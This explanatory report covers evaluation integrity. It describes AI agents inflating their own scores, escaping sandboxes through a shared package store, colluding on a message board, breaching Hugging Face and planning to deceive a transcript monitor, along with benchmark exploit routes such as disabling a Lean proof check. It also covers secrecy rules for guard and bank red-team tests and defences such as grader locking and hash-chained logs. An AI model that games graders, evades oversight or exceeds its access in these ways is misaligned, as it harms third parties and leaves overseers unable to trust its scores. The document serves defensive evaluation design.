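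### Alterations that the next version inherits

In both of those studies the damage ends with the run, but it can last longer when an agent improves itself. A self-improving agent proposes changes to its own harness, tests the changed versions on tasks, keeps the version that scores best and repeats the process from there. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examines changes that raise measured performance without a matching gain in ability, or that break other conditions such as limits on access. In its opening example, two lines in a large and mostly harmless update replace the agent's measured accuracy with a perfect score before the harness saves the result.

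A change that inflates the score survives because the selection step keeps the version that looks best, and every later version starts with the altered code. Once every version has a perfect accuracy score, the score can no longer be used to distinguish good changes from bad ones. An auditor who compares each version with just the previous one will see the alteration only in the round that introduced it, so the auditor also needs to compare versions with the original baseline.

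To test whether this is detectable, Wang, Zhang and Shao planted known tampering in real recorded updates and paired each case with a harmless edit at the same place for comparison. They asked eight AI models to find the tampering. The best, Claude Opus 5, told tampered from harmless edits 90.4% of the time when the researchers pointed to the relevant lines. Finding the lines unaided was harder. The cheaper GPT 5.6 Luna caught 74.9% of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits.

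The researchers used Luna to audit published records from five self-improving systems. It reported tampering in 84.6% of rounds for ADAS, 73.6% for HyperAgents, 63.1% for DGM, 29.6% for ScientistOne and 18.3% for AFlow. The tampering often persisted through the versions that led to the best agent.

These rates should be read with caution because nobody has verified labels for the real updates. An update with many edits gives the auditor many chances to raise a false alarm. If Luna flags 6.3% of harmless edits, and does so independently each time, it will flag something in 28% of updates that contain five harmless edits, which is more than the entire rate for AFlow. False alarms alone would reach the rate for ADAS only with nearly 30 harmless edits per update, so the high rates probably reflect real problems. Those problems needn't be deliberate, since the definition ignores intent and also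 counts honest bugs that corrupt a score.

### The evaluation that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a target program and a known weakness in it. The agent must use the weakness to capture a "flag", a piece of secret data that proves it got in. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

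OpenAI meant to isolate its agents from one another and from the internet. Each agent had its own sandbox, with no direct internet access. But the agents needed software packages, so OpenAI gave them a shared internal store that fetched packages from outside. Both kinds of isolation depended on that store. It wasn't designed to keep its users apart, and the agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another in it. It also had flaws that its maker didn't know about, and the agents used one to reach the internet.

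OpenAI had seen parts of this before. In May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and getting onto the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, but the people on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. In early July the agents' traffic brought the store down. OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access to it, blocked the routes they had used and restarted the evaluations on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Importantly for the test's validity, staff knew by 5 July that the environment did not match its design, and they restarted after repairing the faults they had found without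 recognising the significance of the message board.

OpenAI then let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

### Why the agents wanted to understand the scorer

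Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from this group. The 22% should be at least as high as ExploitGym's estimate, since an impossible task should never have a correct answer. The estimate may be too high, its count of programs may not match OpenAI's count of tasks, or some agents may have got correct answers to impossible tasks by a route the designers did not intend.

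Within hours the agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They could have submitted those flags for full marks, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that a second program would read their transcripts, the records of what each agent did, to check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days looking for ways to deceive this second program, although OpenAI had not switched on any such check.

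Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The agents were looking there for records of other ExploitGym runs that could show how the scorer worked, and this seems to have been a higher priority than finding answer keys. OpenAI's report describes the agents as looking for solutions, as did early press coverage. Fortune (2026) wrote on 29 July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass. The investigators' version is more convincing, because the agents could already generate the flags and many were confident that their task had no legitimate solution.

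However, their evidence has limits. OpenAI chose the dates in scope and could redact non-public information. The three investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they relied on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They could not question the other model, an internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

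### What changed, and what the test could still show

The table sets out what the agents altered between 7 and 13 July, as far as the two reports establish it.

| Part of the test environment | What happened to it | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Separation between agents | About 1,200 agents shared information and divided up work | A success may no longer be one agent's own |
| Barrier to the internet | Agents got through it | Agents could consult outside material |
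| Target programs | Agents prepared easier substitutes, but neither report found that any agent received one | None known |
| Transcripts | At least 96, about 7%, contained faked outputs, all of them small tests | Transcripts cannot settle every doubtful run |
| Scorer | Agents found no general way to defeat the check they expected | No known change, but the real scorer would have accepted a flag obtained by the shortcut |

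OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. This is consistent with the faked outputs in the transcripts, because a log can accurately record what a command returned even if the agent had arranged for it to return something false. The investigators could see the preparations for the faking in the transcripts. They found no case of an agent faking a whole solution this way, but could not rule out that they had missed subtler cases.

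A flag captured by an agent that used the board is therefore poor evidence that a single model can attack the given target through the given weakness. Outside help normally raises scores, but some failures are also poor evidence of what an agent could do, because some agents deliberately wrecked their own runs to gather information for the others. Many more agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and probably never had the chance to submit an answer.

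OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and 1,200 used the main message board. Discarding only those 1,200 would leave a skewed sample that could still include compromised runs. Agents with unsolved tasks were much more likely to use the board, so the remaining runs would contain too many of the easier tasks. Agents also had other channels, and nearly everything else stored in the same place as the board also looked like attempts to cheat on cyber tasks. Counting a run as intact would therefore require positive evidence that it was.

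The broken tasks distort the score even when the agent doesn't misbehave. If the 198 unsolved tasks are impossible, a perfect agent would score 78%, and a reader who didn't know this would underestimate the agent.

The incident shows that groups of these agents can find unknown flaws and break into a real company's systems. The evidence for this is much stronger than the test's evidence for its own claim, and it doesn't depend on a score. How far the finding applies to the products OpenAI sells is a question of external validity. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task fell to less than 1% of its former level when the model ran with the instructions and harness of OpenAI's coding product. That figure comes from the company that sells the products, and it measures how models tend to behave, so it doesn't show that they have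 lost the ability to attack.

### When the organisers leave the door open

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own cyber evaluations. On 23 July, Anthropic stopped all such evaluations and began reviewing transcripts. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which its Claude models had got into real organisations' systems. According to *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026), the review covered 141,006 runs, and the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal prototype.

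When Anthropic published this on 30 July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models "broke out" of an isolated environment. *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (Valverde, 2026) gives Anthropic's explanation that a configuration error had left internet access open after a misunderstanding with its outside testing partner, Irregular, and that the models had not deliberately tried to escape. If this account is right, the models did not alter the environment, which had never matched the design's isolated surroundings and fictional targets. Anthropic has an interest in this explanation, but a missing barrier is fairly easy to verify from configuration records.

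The two cases need different remedies. OpenAI's agents defeated a barrier, so OpenAI needs stronger barriers and several independent ones. Anthropic had no barrier where it thought it had one, and would have discovered this by simply trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before the first run.

Attacking a real company also changes what the evaluation measures. An evaluation against a fictional company measures skill against defences that the designers chose. Once the agent attacks a real company, the score depends on whatever defences that company has. Three incidents are a tiny fraction of 141,006 runs, but q in the bias formula is the share of runs with open internet access, which could be far larger than the share with break-ins. An agent that quietly looked something up would also have had an altered test, without harming anyone.

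The error produced evidence of how models behave in a real situation, which the intended test could not have done. Researchers often doubt whether a model behaves the same way in a staged situation as in a real one. Paganini reports that each of the three models behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real. But each case is a single uncontrolled episode, so it can do little more than prompt a better experiment.

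### Whether "cheating" is the right word

Cheating normally means knowingly breaking a rule, and much of what happened in ExploitGym fits that definition. The instructions told agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that other approaches would fail. In the reasoning they wrote as they worked, agents recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task and discussed how to hide their methods from the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, calls it cheating without qualification.

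The later findings make it hard to maintain that the models didn't see breaking the ExploitGym rules as cheating, a possibility raised in Fortune's early article. The instructions were clear, though other circumstances help to explain the agents' behaviour. Some had been given impossible tasks. Once they reached the message board, agents also received assignments from other agents and may have taken these as instructions, since OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some settings.

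The rules were much less clear in Thaman's benchmark. Nothing told the models to leave the grader's files alone, and among models that showed their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, often that the shortcut was more efficient. An employee who found a ready-made index next to a huge log would probably use it and expect to be thanked. The invented accuracy figures are different, because no reasonable reading of "report the accuracy" permits making them up. In Anthropic's case, "cheating" is the wrong word for the initial attacks if the models were doing what the test asked against targets they believed were fictional. The word might fit a model that continued after recognising that a target was real.

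Whether an attempt is classed as cheating can greatly change the published score. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), METR's estimate of how long a task the model can handle rose from 11.3 hours to more than 270 when attempts classed as cheating counted as successes. Organisers can avoid some disputes over classification by writing down before the run which files, tools and routes are off limits and how a breach will affect the score. They can then check the log to see whether an agent crossed a stated limit, without having to judge its intent.

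## Fixing the design and separating those who know it from those tested

The baseline is the approved record of how an exercise should run, including which files and routes are forbidden. The organiser has to finish it before the exercise starts and keep it from the people being tested. Under the U.S. Department of Energy's 1999 protocol for guard tests, the guards know that a mock attack is coming but not what the plan is. The European rules for covert test cyberattacks on banks go further, and the bank's security staff are not told that there is a test at all.

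### What to write down before the start

The baseline should cover the scenario, rules, staffing, equipment, scoring and stopping conditions, each in enough detail for a stranger to check. For staffing, it could list the names and posts from last month's roster, because "a normal night shift" is too vague to compare with the people who turn up. Stopping conditions are easy to forget, but without them a controller who sees one side losing can stop the exercise on safety grounds, and nobody will know whether he would have done the same if that side had been winning.

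Someone outside the tested unit then reads the baseline, approves it and keeps a signed copy that the unit cannot edit. The approver has to know enough about the work to object without asking the tested unit for advice, since asking would reveal the plan.

The organiser also lists everyone who knows the plan, recording what each person knows, who told them, when and why, and adds a line for every later disclosure. If somebody suspects a leak, the list shows whom to ask. The risk of a leak rises as the list grows. If each person independently had a 2% chance of letting something slip, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with five people (1 − 0.98⁵) and about 45% with 30. The 2% is invented and real leaks are not independent, but the risk grows quickly with the number of people under any similar assumption.

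The American and European rules require most of these steps, but neither requires a dated record of every disclosure. The table compares them on the six parts of the baseline.

| Part of the baseline | American guard tests | European cyber tests |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Inspectors choose the target and develop the attack; the site's trusted agent agrees the details | The control team lead picks at least three scenarios that an intelligence firm has proposed |
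| Rules | The site's own procedures, if the inspectors find them reasonable and fair | A test plan lists allowed and forbidden techniques, with ethical limits on deceiving staff |
| Staffing | The regular shift at its normal posts | No entry; the defenders carry on as usual because they do not know |
| Equipment | Laser gear that the inspectors obtain and that records each engagement | The bank's live systems, with any peculiarities noted in the plan |
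| Scoring | The inspectors set the criteria and decide where evaluators stand | Flags for each system |
| Stopping | The objectives are met, or further useful activity is unlikely | At least 12 weeks of attack, then an end date that all the informed parties agree |

### The 1999 protocol for guard tests

A primary trusted agent negotiates with the inspectors and must have the authority to approve scenario events on the site's behalf. Planners, safety officers and building managers who learn part of the plan also count as trusted agents, so people can become trusted agents just by hearing about the test, whether or not anyone considered them discreet.

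The inspectors assign counterparts to the site's test director and to the senior controller. The test director's counterpart is a senior federal official, and the senior controller's is usually a specialist under contract to the inspectors. Someone from headquarters is therefore in the room while the site works out the details. The inspectors can also refuse to hold a planned test if they think its restrictions are so severe that the results would not be valid.

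The U.S. Department of Energy counts only what happens inside an exercise window. The window normally opens when the guards, attackers and controllers are all in place and the safety requirements have been met. It closes when the test has met its objectives or when nothing useful is likely to follow. Each run of a scenario has its own window. The window gives the controllers a definite moment to compare the people present with the baseline.

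During the window, the regular members of the shift must work at their usual posts. This rule includes the ban on substituting stronger guards. The inspectors learn what is normal by watching the guards on duty beforehand, and the controllers enforce it. The department also says that a shift that works only during the day on weekdays should not face a night attack, and that tests lasting several days should use a different shift each day. For limited tests of a single skill, it prefers to pick guards at random, which takes the choice away from their managers.

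### Where the protocol relies on discretion

These rules make it hard for a site to pick an easy target, bring in a stronger team or grade its own guards. They do much less to prevent leaks. The U.S. Department of Energy describes trusted agents as "in general, neutral individuals", but the guard contractor usually appoints the primary ones. A primary agent is often also the test director or senior controller. A contractor's employee may therefore approve the attack plan, direct the test and go back to work the next day with the guards who took it. The protocol requires these people to keep the plan confidential but does not mention signed confidentiality agreements, a list of who knows the plan, or a penalty for disclosing it.

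Information can also leak from the attackers' side. If the scenario includes an insider, the site can supply one of its own employees to play the role, and that employee joins fully in the attackers' planning. The attackers may be security officers from the department's other sites, and some may well have friends among the site's guards.

The baseline for normal posture is only as reliable as the inspectors' earlier observations. Managers who know when inspectors are coming can distort those observations, just as they could distort the snapshot at Y-12. If they do, the controllers, most of whom work for the site, will enforce the wrong baseline.

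The protocol also applies only to tests in headquarters' own inspections. Y-12 staged the compromised tests of June 2003 for its own security plan.

### Covert tests of European banks

In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) of 2022 requires selected financial firms to undergo a covert test of this kind, called a threat-led penetration test, normally at least every three years. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains the detailed requirements. It closely follows the TIBER-EU framework, so firms can use the framework as a handbook.

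A bank needs several approvals before the attack can begin. Within three months of receiving notice of a test, it sends the authority a project charter and a code name. Within six months it submits a scope document, which its own board must also approve. The document lists every critical function of the bank and gives a reason for leaving any of them out, so the bank cannot quietly omit its weakest system. The authority then approves the intelligence report, which contains the scenarios, and finally the red team's test plan. The plan describes the expected route of each attack, the flags and the timetable. The control team lead and the test managers must both approve any later change to the plan.

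The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) recommends making the control team as small as possible. The team normally has a lead, some experts on the bank's systems and one senior executive, and sometimes includes people from outside suppliers. To keep it small, the ECB advises banks to choose the experts with the broadest knowledge. A lawyer might help with one contract without joining the team, but the bank should explain the need for secrecy to the lawyer and may ask for a signed non-disclosure agreement. The control team must work separately from the red team, the blue team and the intelligence provider.

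The bank proposes the members of the control team, and the test manager validates the list and any later change to it. The test manager is not accountable for the team's actions or for the outcome of the test. The European Commission wants each test to have at least one alternate test manager. It strongly encourages authorities to choose test managers who are not supervising the same bank at the time, partly to protect secrecy and partly so the bank can treat the test as a chance to learn.

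Only the control team, the bank's board, the testers, the intelligence provider and the authority may know about the test, and each may know only what it needs to. The European Commission reasons that security staff who knew about a test would probably be more alert than usual, which would change the outcome. This is plausible, although the regulation cites no measurement of the size of the effect. Secrecy also reduces the need for a rule about normal posture, because a manager who does not know about a test has no reason to strengthen a shift for it.

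The control team must consult the test managers before it involves anyone from the blue team. One good reason to involve a staff member is that they have already noticed the attack. Telling that person and asking for silence may stop the news from reaching everybody else.

### What a test attestation confirms

The test attestation confirms that the test met the requirements, so that authorities in other EU countries can recognise it. It does not certify that the bank is secure. The ECB does not grade these tests as passed or failed, and a bank can receive an attestation even if the red team captured every flag.

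The European Commission specifies what the attestation must contain:

- the start and end dates, and the length of the attack phase in days;
- the critical functions in scope, and any of them that the testers did not test;
- the other firms and suppliers that took part;
- whether the bank used internal testers;
- the documents that the authority examined.

It need not mention how many flags the red team captured or what help it received. The separate summary report must include both, along with any departures from the test plan. Neither document has to give the number of people who knew about the test.

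According to the ECB, the attestation may be withheld if the bank or its control team inappropriately tells the blue team about the test. The words "may" and "inappropriately" leave room for judgement. A disclosure the test manager agreed to beforehand is not a breach, and a receptionist who overhears a code name learns much less than an analyst who sees the timetable. A test manager who thinks the attestation is at risk must warn the control team lead as soon as possible, in case the bank can still fix the problem. This is fair to the bank and will often work when a document is missing, but it cannot undo a leak once the blue team knows what to look for.

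### When a firm attacks itself

Some firms may use their own employees as the red team. A recital to DORA, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, explains that this lets them take advantage of staff they already have. The largest banks, which EU law classes as significant, must always use external testers. For other firms the European Union and the European Commission set these conditions:

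- The authority must approve the use of internal testers and verify that the firm has enough resources and has avoided conflicts of interest in both the design and the execution of the test.
- The threat intelligence provider must come from outside.
- The team must have a lead and at least two other members, all of whom have worked for the firm, or for an IT provider in the same group, for the previous 12 months.
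- The firm must have a written policy on the testers' suitability, training and possible conflicts of interest, and review it periodically.
- The firm must disclose the use of internal testers in its first submission to the authority, in the red team's report and in the summary report.
- External testers must carry out every third test.

A team that mixes internal and external testers counts as internal, so a firm cannot satisfy the last condition by adding one consultant. The condition is still fairly weak, because a firm that tests once every three years could go nine years between external tests.

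The ECB is stricter and allows internal testers only in exceptional circumstances. The firm must confirm that these testers would not help the blue team in an incident. The ECB admits that their existing knowledge, such as how the firm detects intruders, is difficult to deal with, and that they may be less open about what they did. The 12-month rule makes such knowledge almost certain. Using employees could bias the result in either direction, because they may get further than an outsider if they know where the alarms are, or try less hard if they like their colleagues. The ECB recommends that at least one experienced external test manager join them.

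### What the European rules leave to trust

Under these rules a bank needs outside approval for its choice of scope, control team and attackers, and it cannot change the plan alone. Its remaining influence over the test comes mostly from the discretion of the control team, whose members work among the people they are testing. The ECB acknowledges that they may find it hard to do their normal jobs without raising suspicion. At least one of them must also be able to learn what the blue team has detected.

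The ECB's guidance allows the senior executive on the team to be the chief information security officer, who in many companies runs the department under test and would be embarrassed if it did badly. A bank can avoid this conflict by choosing its chief operating officer, whom the guidance also allows. The intelligence provider is another possible source of leaks, because the ECB lets it consult the bank's own threat analysts once the control team lead has taken steps to keep the test secret.

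The authority sees only part of this. The test manager hears from the red team at least weekly during the attack, but the authority bases the attestation on documents that come mostly from the bank and its testers. The bank also selects and pays the external testers, who may hope for another contract. The European Commission deals with that risk by requiring at least five references from earlier work and letting the authority object to a testing firm before the bank signs. These checks may keep out poor testers, but an informal hint would not appear in the documents.

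### The cost in time, safety and learning

Critics can fairly object that secrecy and outside approval make an exercise slower, more dangerous and less instructive. The ECB's estimates support the complaint about time. The four phases add up to 60 to 63 weeks. Multiplying the estimated weekly hours by the length of each phase gives roughly 410 to 950 hours for the control team lead and 250 to 530 for each other member. A team of five would spend between 1,400 and 3,100 hours, not counting the time of the testers, the intelligence firm or the authority.

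Much of that time would be necessary even if everybody knew about the test, because the bank would still have to hire testers and manage the risks of attacking live systems. The estimates do not show how much secrecy adds. Legislators responded by limiting who has to pay. According to a recital published with the European Union's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), the article of DORA that requires the tests, only a small percentage of financial firms should bear the cost. The European Commission also limits the authority's approvals to documents and decisions that directly affect the test. Organisations outside these rules can manage with much less. For example, a hospital measuring its response to a fire could write a two-page baseline and ask a manager from another hospital to approve it.

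The objection about safety is harder to answer. A blue team that believes an attack is real may shut down critical servers or call the police. The ECB therefore wants trusted people at the top of the bank's incident-reporting chain, and lets the control team halt the test at any time. Before the attack, the bank must also check that it has backups and can restore its systems. But the test also measures how the blue team escalates an incident, and if the control team stops an escalation, the test can no longer show what the bank would have done next. So the ECB tells control teams to step in only if the escalation would do unwanted harm to the business or wrongly involve outsiders.

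In guard tests, safety makes the plan harder to keep secret. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, growing concern about safety led to longer and more detailed planning, up to several months for a test with laser equipment, so sites had to play a much larger part in it. Each safety officer or building manager who checks the plan also learns it. The department aims for a "reasonable balance" between safety and realism, with safety coordinators from both headquarters and the site. That seems right when people are running around with weapons in buildings that contain nuclear material. The organiser can still limit what each person learns, for example by telling a building manager which corridor to clear without saying which way the attackers will come.

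The European frameworks postpone learning until after the attack, when the control team lead tells the blue team that there was a test. The European Commission gives the red team four weeks to report what it did. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the blue team must report what it detected, and the two sides must replay the attack together step by step. They also hold a joint session, called purple teaming, on the weaknesses they found and on anything the red team did not manage to test. The firm must then write a plan that gives the root cause of each problem and names who will fix it. The 1999 guard protocol does not describe a joint review, although it lets the site send its own evaluators to watch.

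During the delay, the blue team may go on making the same mistake for 12 weeks or more. If the red team finds a critical vulnerability, the ECB lets the control team start repairs during the test, in close consultation with the test manager. The ECB also argues that secrecy increases learning, since a bank that warns its blue team will not discover how well it detects and responds to an unexpected attack. This argument is convincing for detection, which staff cannot demonstrate once they know what is coming, but less so for skills such as restoring a server from a backup, which they can practise openly in the three years between covert tests.

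## Locking and recording a computer test environment

Organisers can check a computer test environment against its baseline much more exactly than they can check a guard roster, because a program can compare every file with the approved copy. The procedure below suits both AI agents and people who attack or defend a simulated network, although most of the evidence on how well it works comes from AI agents.

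1. Build the environment from a written definition and number each version.
2. Take a fingerprint of every file and disk image, and give the list to the approver.
3. Put the grader and the answers where participants can't reach them.
4. Give participants only the access that the task needs.
5. Try to get past the network limits from inside before the first run.
6. Send the log to a separate system during the run.
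7. Compare the environment with the baseline at the end.
8. Discard the environment and build a new one for the next run.

### Building the environment and fingerprinting it

The definition is a text file that lists the operating system, software and files a program should install, and who may use them. Someone who sets up a server by hand will forget some of what they did, but with a written definition the approver can read exactly what changed since the last version. The file should name exact versions, because installing the latest release of a package may produce a different environment next month. It should also set the AI model, its instructions, and its time and token limits. The program uses the definition to build an image, which is a stored copy of the whole disk. The organiser can start any number of identical machines from that image.

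The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short code of fixed length that a hash function computes from a file of any length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64 characters whether the file contains one word or a whole disk. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls a hash function secure if nobody can feasibly find a file that matches a given hash, or two different files with the same hash. Any change to a file will almost certainly change its hash, so the approver can keep a list of hashes instead of a copy of the environment.

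The approver has to keep the list of approved hashes out of the tested team's reach, because someone who can edit both a file and the list can make them match. Even then, a match shows only that the files are the ones the approver accepted. A broken task, such as one of the apparently impossible ones in ExploitGym, would still pass the check. File hashes also don't cover memory, so an agent that shares a running process with the grader may be able to change the grader's memory without touching its file.

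### Locking the grader

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured the effect of locking the grader. Each run gave an agent a fresh folder with the data, a program that trains a small machine-learning model and the grader that scores the model. The agent could edit the programs to improve the score. The three tasks were predicting credit risk, classifying pictures and telling positive sentences from negative ones. The agents used two small language models, TinyLlama and Qwen.

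The experiment had four "trust regimes", which differed in what the agent could change or read. When the grader was locked, the agent could still edit its own copy of the scoring program, but the harness ignored that copy and calculated the score with a clean one stored elsewhere. When the test data was locked, the harness blocked any attempt to open it during training.

Atinafu and Cohen first ran a script that tried both grader tampering and data leakage, 120 times per regime with each model. They then ran ordinary agents, asked only to improve the score, 240 times per regime with each model. The table gives the share of runs in which tampering or leakage succeeded, which was the same for both models.

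| Trust regime | Script: grader tampering | Script: data leakage | Ordinary agents: grader tampering | Ordinary agents: data leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing locked | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Grader locked | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Test data locked | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Both locked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each lock stopped one attack and did nothing about the other, so an organiser needs both.

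The 50% rate of attempted tampering is harder to interpret because Atinafu and Cohen counted any edit to the scoring program, whatever the reason for it. They also do not report separate results for the two versions of the agent, each of which accounted for half of the ordinary runs. One version may have edited the program every time and the other never, in which case 50% is not typical of either. The zero for leakage counts only recorded attempts, and the logging could miss files opened by a second program that the first one had started.

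In another set of runs, the agent changed nothing. The detectors raised no false alarms, but with the grader unlocked, the reported score still differed from the reference score in 7 of 120 runs with TinyLlama and 4 of 120 with Qwen. Atinafu and Cohen sensibly classed these mismatches as inconclusive, because a mismatch can have innocent causes and is not enough evidence of tampering on its own.

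Locking the grader increased the median running time by 25–31% for ordinary agents, but locking everything added only about 2% when the agent changed nothing. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the gap to the extra scoring rounds and checks that an active agent triggers. A batch of runs that took 10 hours would take about 13, which seems acceptable for a score that will be published. But both models tested are far weaker than current ones, which may try to get around the lock.

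### Following the whole path to the score

A locked grader can still give a wrong score if something harmful reaches it by a permitted route. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) models everything between the agent and its score as a sequence: set-up, the agent's work, the handover of its files, grading, collection of the score, and release of logs and feedback. It sets seven conditions for a sound result. Software can check the first six from records of the run, but the seventh requires judgement.

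| Condition | Example of a breach |
|---|---|
| Hidden material stays hidden from the agent | The agent reads the answers |
| The agent does not control anything that belongs to the grader | The agent edits the scoring program |
| Only declared files pass from the agent to the grader | An undeclared file affects the grading |
| The score comes from the grader's own output | The harness reads the score from a file the agent wrote |
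| A failure does not count as a pass | The grader crashes and the run gets full marks |
| Logs, feedback and leftovers do not reveal or carry over what they should not | An agent finds files from an earlier run |
| The accepted work is what the task was meant to measure | The agent submits copied answers in the right format |

Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, keeps the agent and the grader in separate containers (isolated packages of software that can share a machine) and copies the agent's output to the grader's container at the end. Zheng and colleagues describe two runs in which this separation did not keep the scores valid. Both runs got full marks, although neither agent entered the grader's container. In the first, the agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. It submitted a file that switched off part of the check, and because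 the grader had to build that file, it accepted an invalid proof. In the second, the agent had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. It found the hidden answers in a public online copy of the task and converted them to the required format.

The team also examined 419 episodes in which agents had tried to exploit a test, to see which ones each of six protective measures would have made impossible by itself. Grading in a separate environment was by far the most effective, removing the problem in 82–95% of the affected tasks for each of the first four conditions. Hiding the grader's files until grading began gave most of the same protection for hidden material. Making the task files read-only removed about a third of the problems with control of the grader. Running the agent under an account without administrator rights removed roughly half of the problems with the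 first two conditions.

None of the six measures helped when a grader treated failures as passes or accepted work that didn't do what the task was meant to require. The organiser has to fix those faults in the grader itself. One way to test for them is to submit an empty file, a corrupted file and a program that never finishes, and check that all three fail. The percentages also overstate how well the measures work, because they leave out the possibility that an agent will try another route when it finds one closed.

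### Limiting access and testing the network

An agent that only has to edit a few files needs an ordinary user account, permission to write in one folder, and no passwords for other systems. Deciding this is fairly easy, but confirming that the agent has no other access is harder.

Zheng and colleagues give an example from SkillsBench, another benchmark. The agent had an ordinary account and could not write to the folder that held the graded output. However, the sandbox provider ran a management service on the same machine that accepted requests from inside the sandbox without a password. The agent used this service to write its answer into the protected folder. The grader rejected the answer and scored it zero, but the agent had still got around the write restriction. The task's designers could not have found the problem by reading their own files, because the service was part of the sandbox.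 An organiser can look for such services by logging in with the participant's account and listing every service that responds.

Blocking internet access matters most when the answers are online and the agent has a reason to look for them. NIST reports that when the testing company Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, models' performance fell by about 15%. But in the analysis of 419 episodes, a network block removed only 2% of the problems, because most of the exploits used something already on the machine.

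Terminal-Bench leaves the internet open so that it can test agents with all their usual tools. It tells agents not to look for solutions online and describes this instruction as "surprisingly effective". After users found cheating on the leaderboard for an earlier version, Terminal-Bench also began to require a full record of every passing run and to give a zero to any run that used a solution found online.

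If the design calls for a network block, the organiser should test it from the participant's account before the first run. The organiser should try a forbidden website, numeric addresses, other participants' machines, and any permitted service that can fetch things from outside, like the package store that OpenAI's agents used. The test should also include one connection that ought to work, because a faulty test program may report that everything is blocked. Repeating the test during and after the run will catch some configuration changes, but no list of tests will cover a flaw that nobody knows about.

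### How a hash chain exposes an edit

The log should record each command and its result, the files opened and changed, network connections, what the participant submitted and how the grader arrived at the score. The organiser then needs a way to tell whether anybody has edited it. In a hash-chained log, every entry has a hash that also covers the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the hash stored with entry i, and h(0) is an agreed starting value. Each hash depends on the previous one, and so indirectly on every earlier entry.

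Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand, so this example uses a toy function that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the last two digits. The log records scores of 40, 55 and 38 from three runs, and the chain starts at 0.

| Entry | Score | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 7 × 0 + 40 = 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 55 | 7 × 40 + 55 = 335 | 35 |
| 3 | 38 | 7 × 35 + 38 = 283 | 83 |

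Now suppose someone changes the second score from 55 to 95. An auditor who recalculates the second hash gets 7 × 40 + 95 = 375, which gives 75. The stored hash is 35, so the auditor can tell that the record was edited.

The culprit could replace the stored 35 with 75. The second entry would then look right, but the third would not, because 7 × 75 + 38 = 563 gives 63 and the stored hash is 83. The culprit could then replace the 83 with 63. The hashes would be 40, 75 and 63, every calculation would work, and nobody could detect the edit from the log alone. An auditor who had kept a copy of the original last hash, 83, would see that the log had changed.

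The toy function is easy to cheat because a second score of 155 would also produce 35. With a secure hash function, nobody can feasibly find such a substitute.

### Where to keep the last hash

Someone can also shorten a hash-chained log by deleting its last entries. The remaining entries still form a valid chain, so the log looks like that of a shorter exercise. In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) discuss this weakness in their own software, which screens genome-editing plans and records its decisions in a hash-chained log. In the released version, one administrator controls both the log and the program that checks it. The chain can reveal accidental damage and tampering by people without special access, but the administrator could rewrite or shorten it unnoticed. They recommend regularly sending the last hash to a store run by a second party. Their software can also check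 the log against a separately kept count of its entries.

Entries added since the last copy left the system are unprotected. If the organiser sends a hash every ten minutes, an administrator can rewrite up to the last ten minutes of entries. Sending each entry to the separate system as it happens leaves a much smaller gap. Schneier and Kelsey recommend this in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* if a fast and reliable connection is always available. Data centres normally have such a connection.

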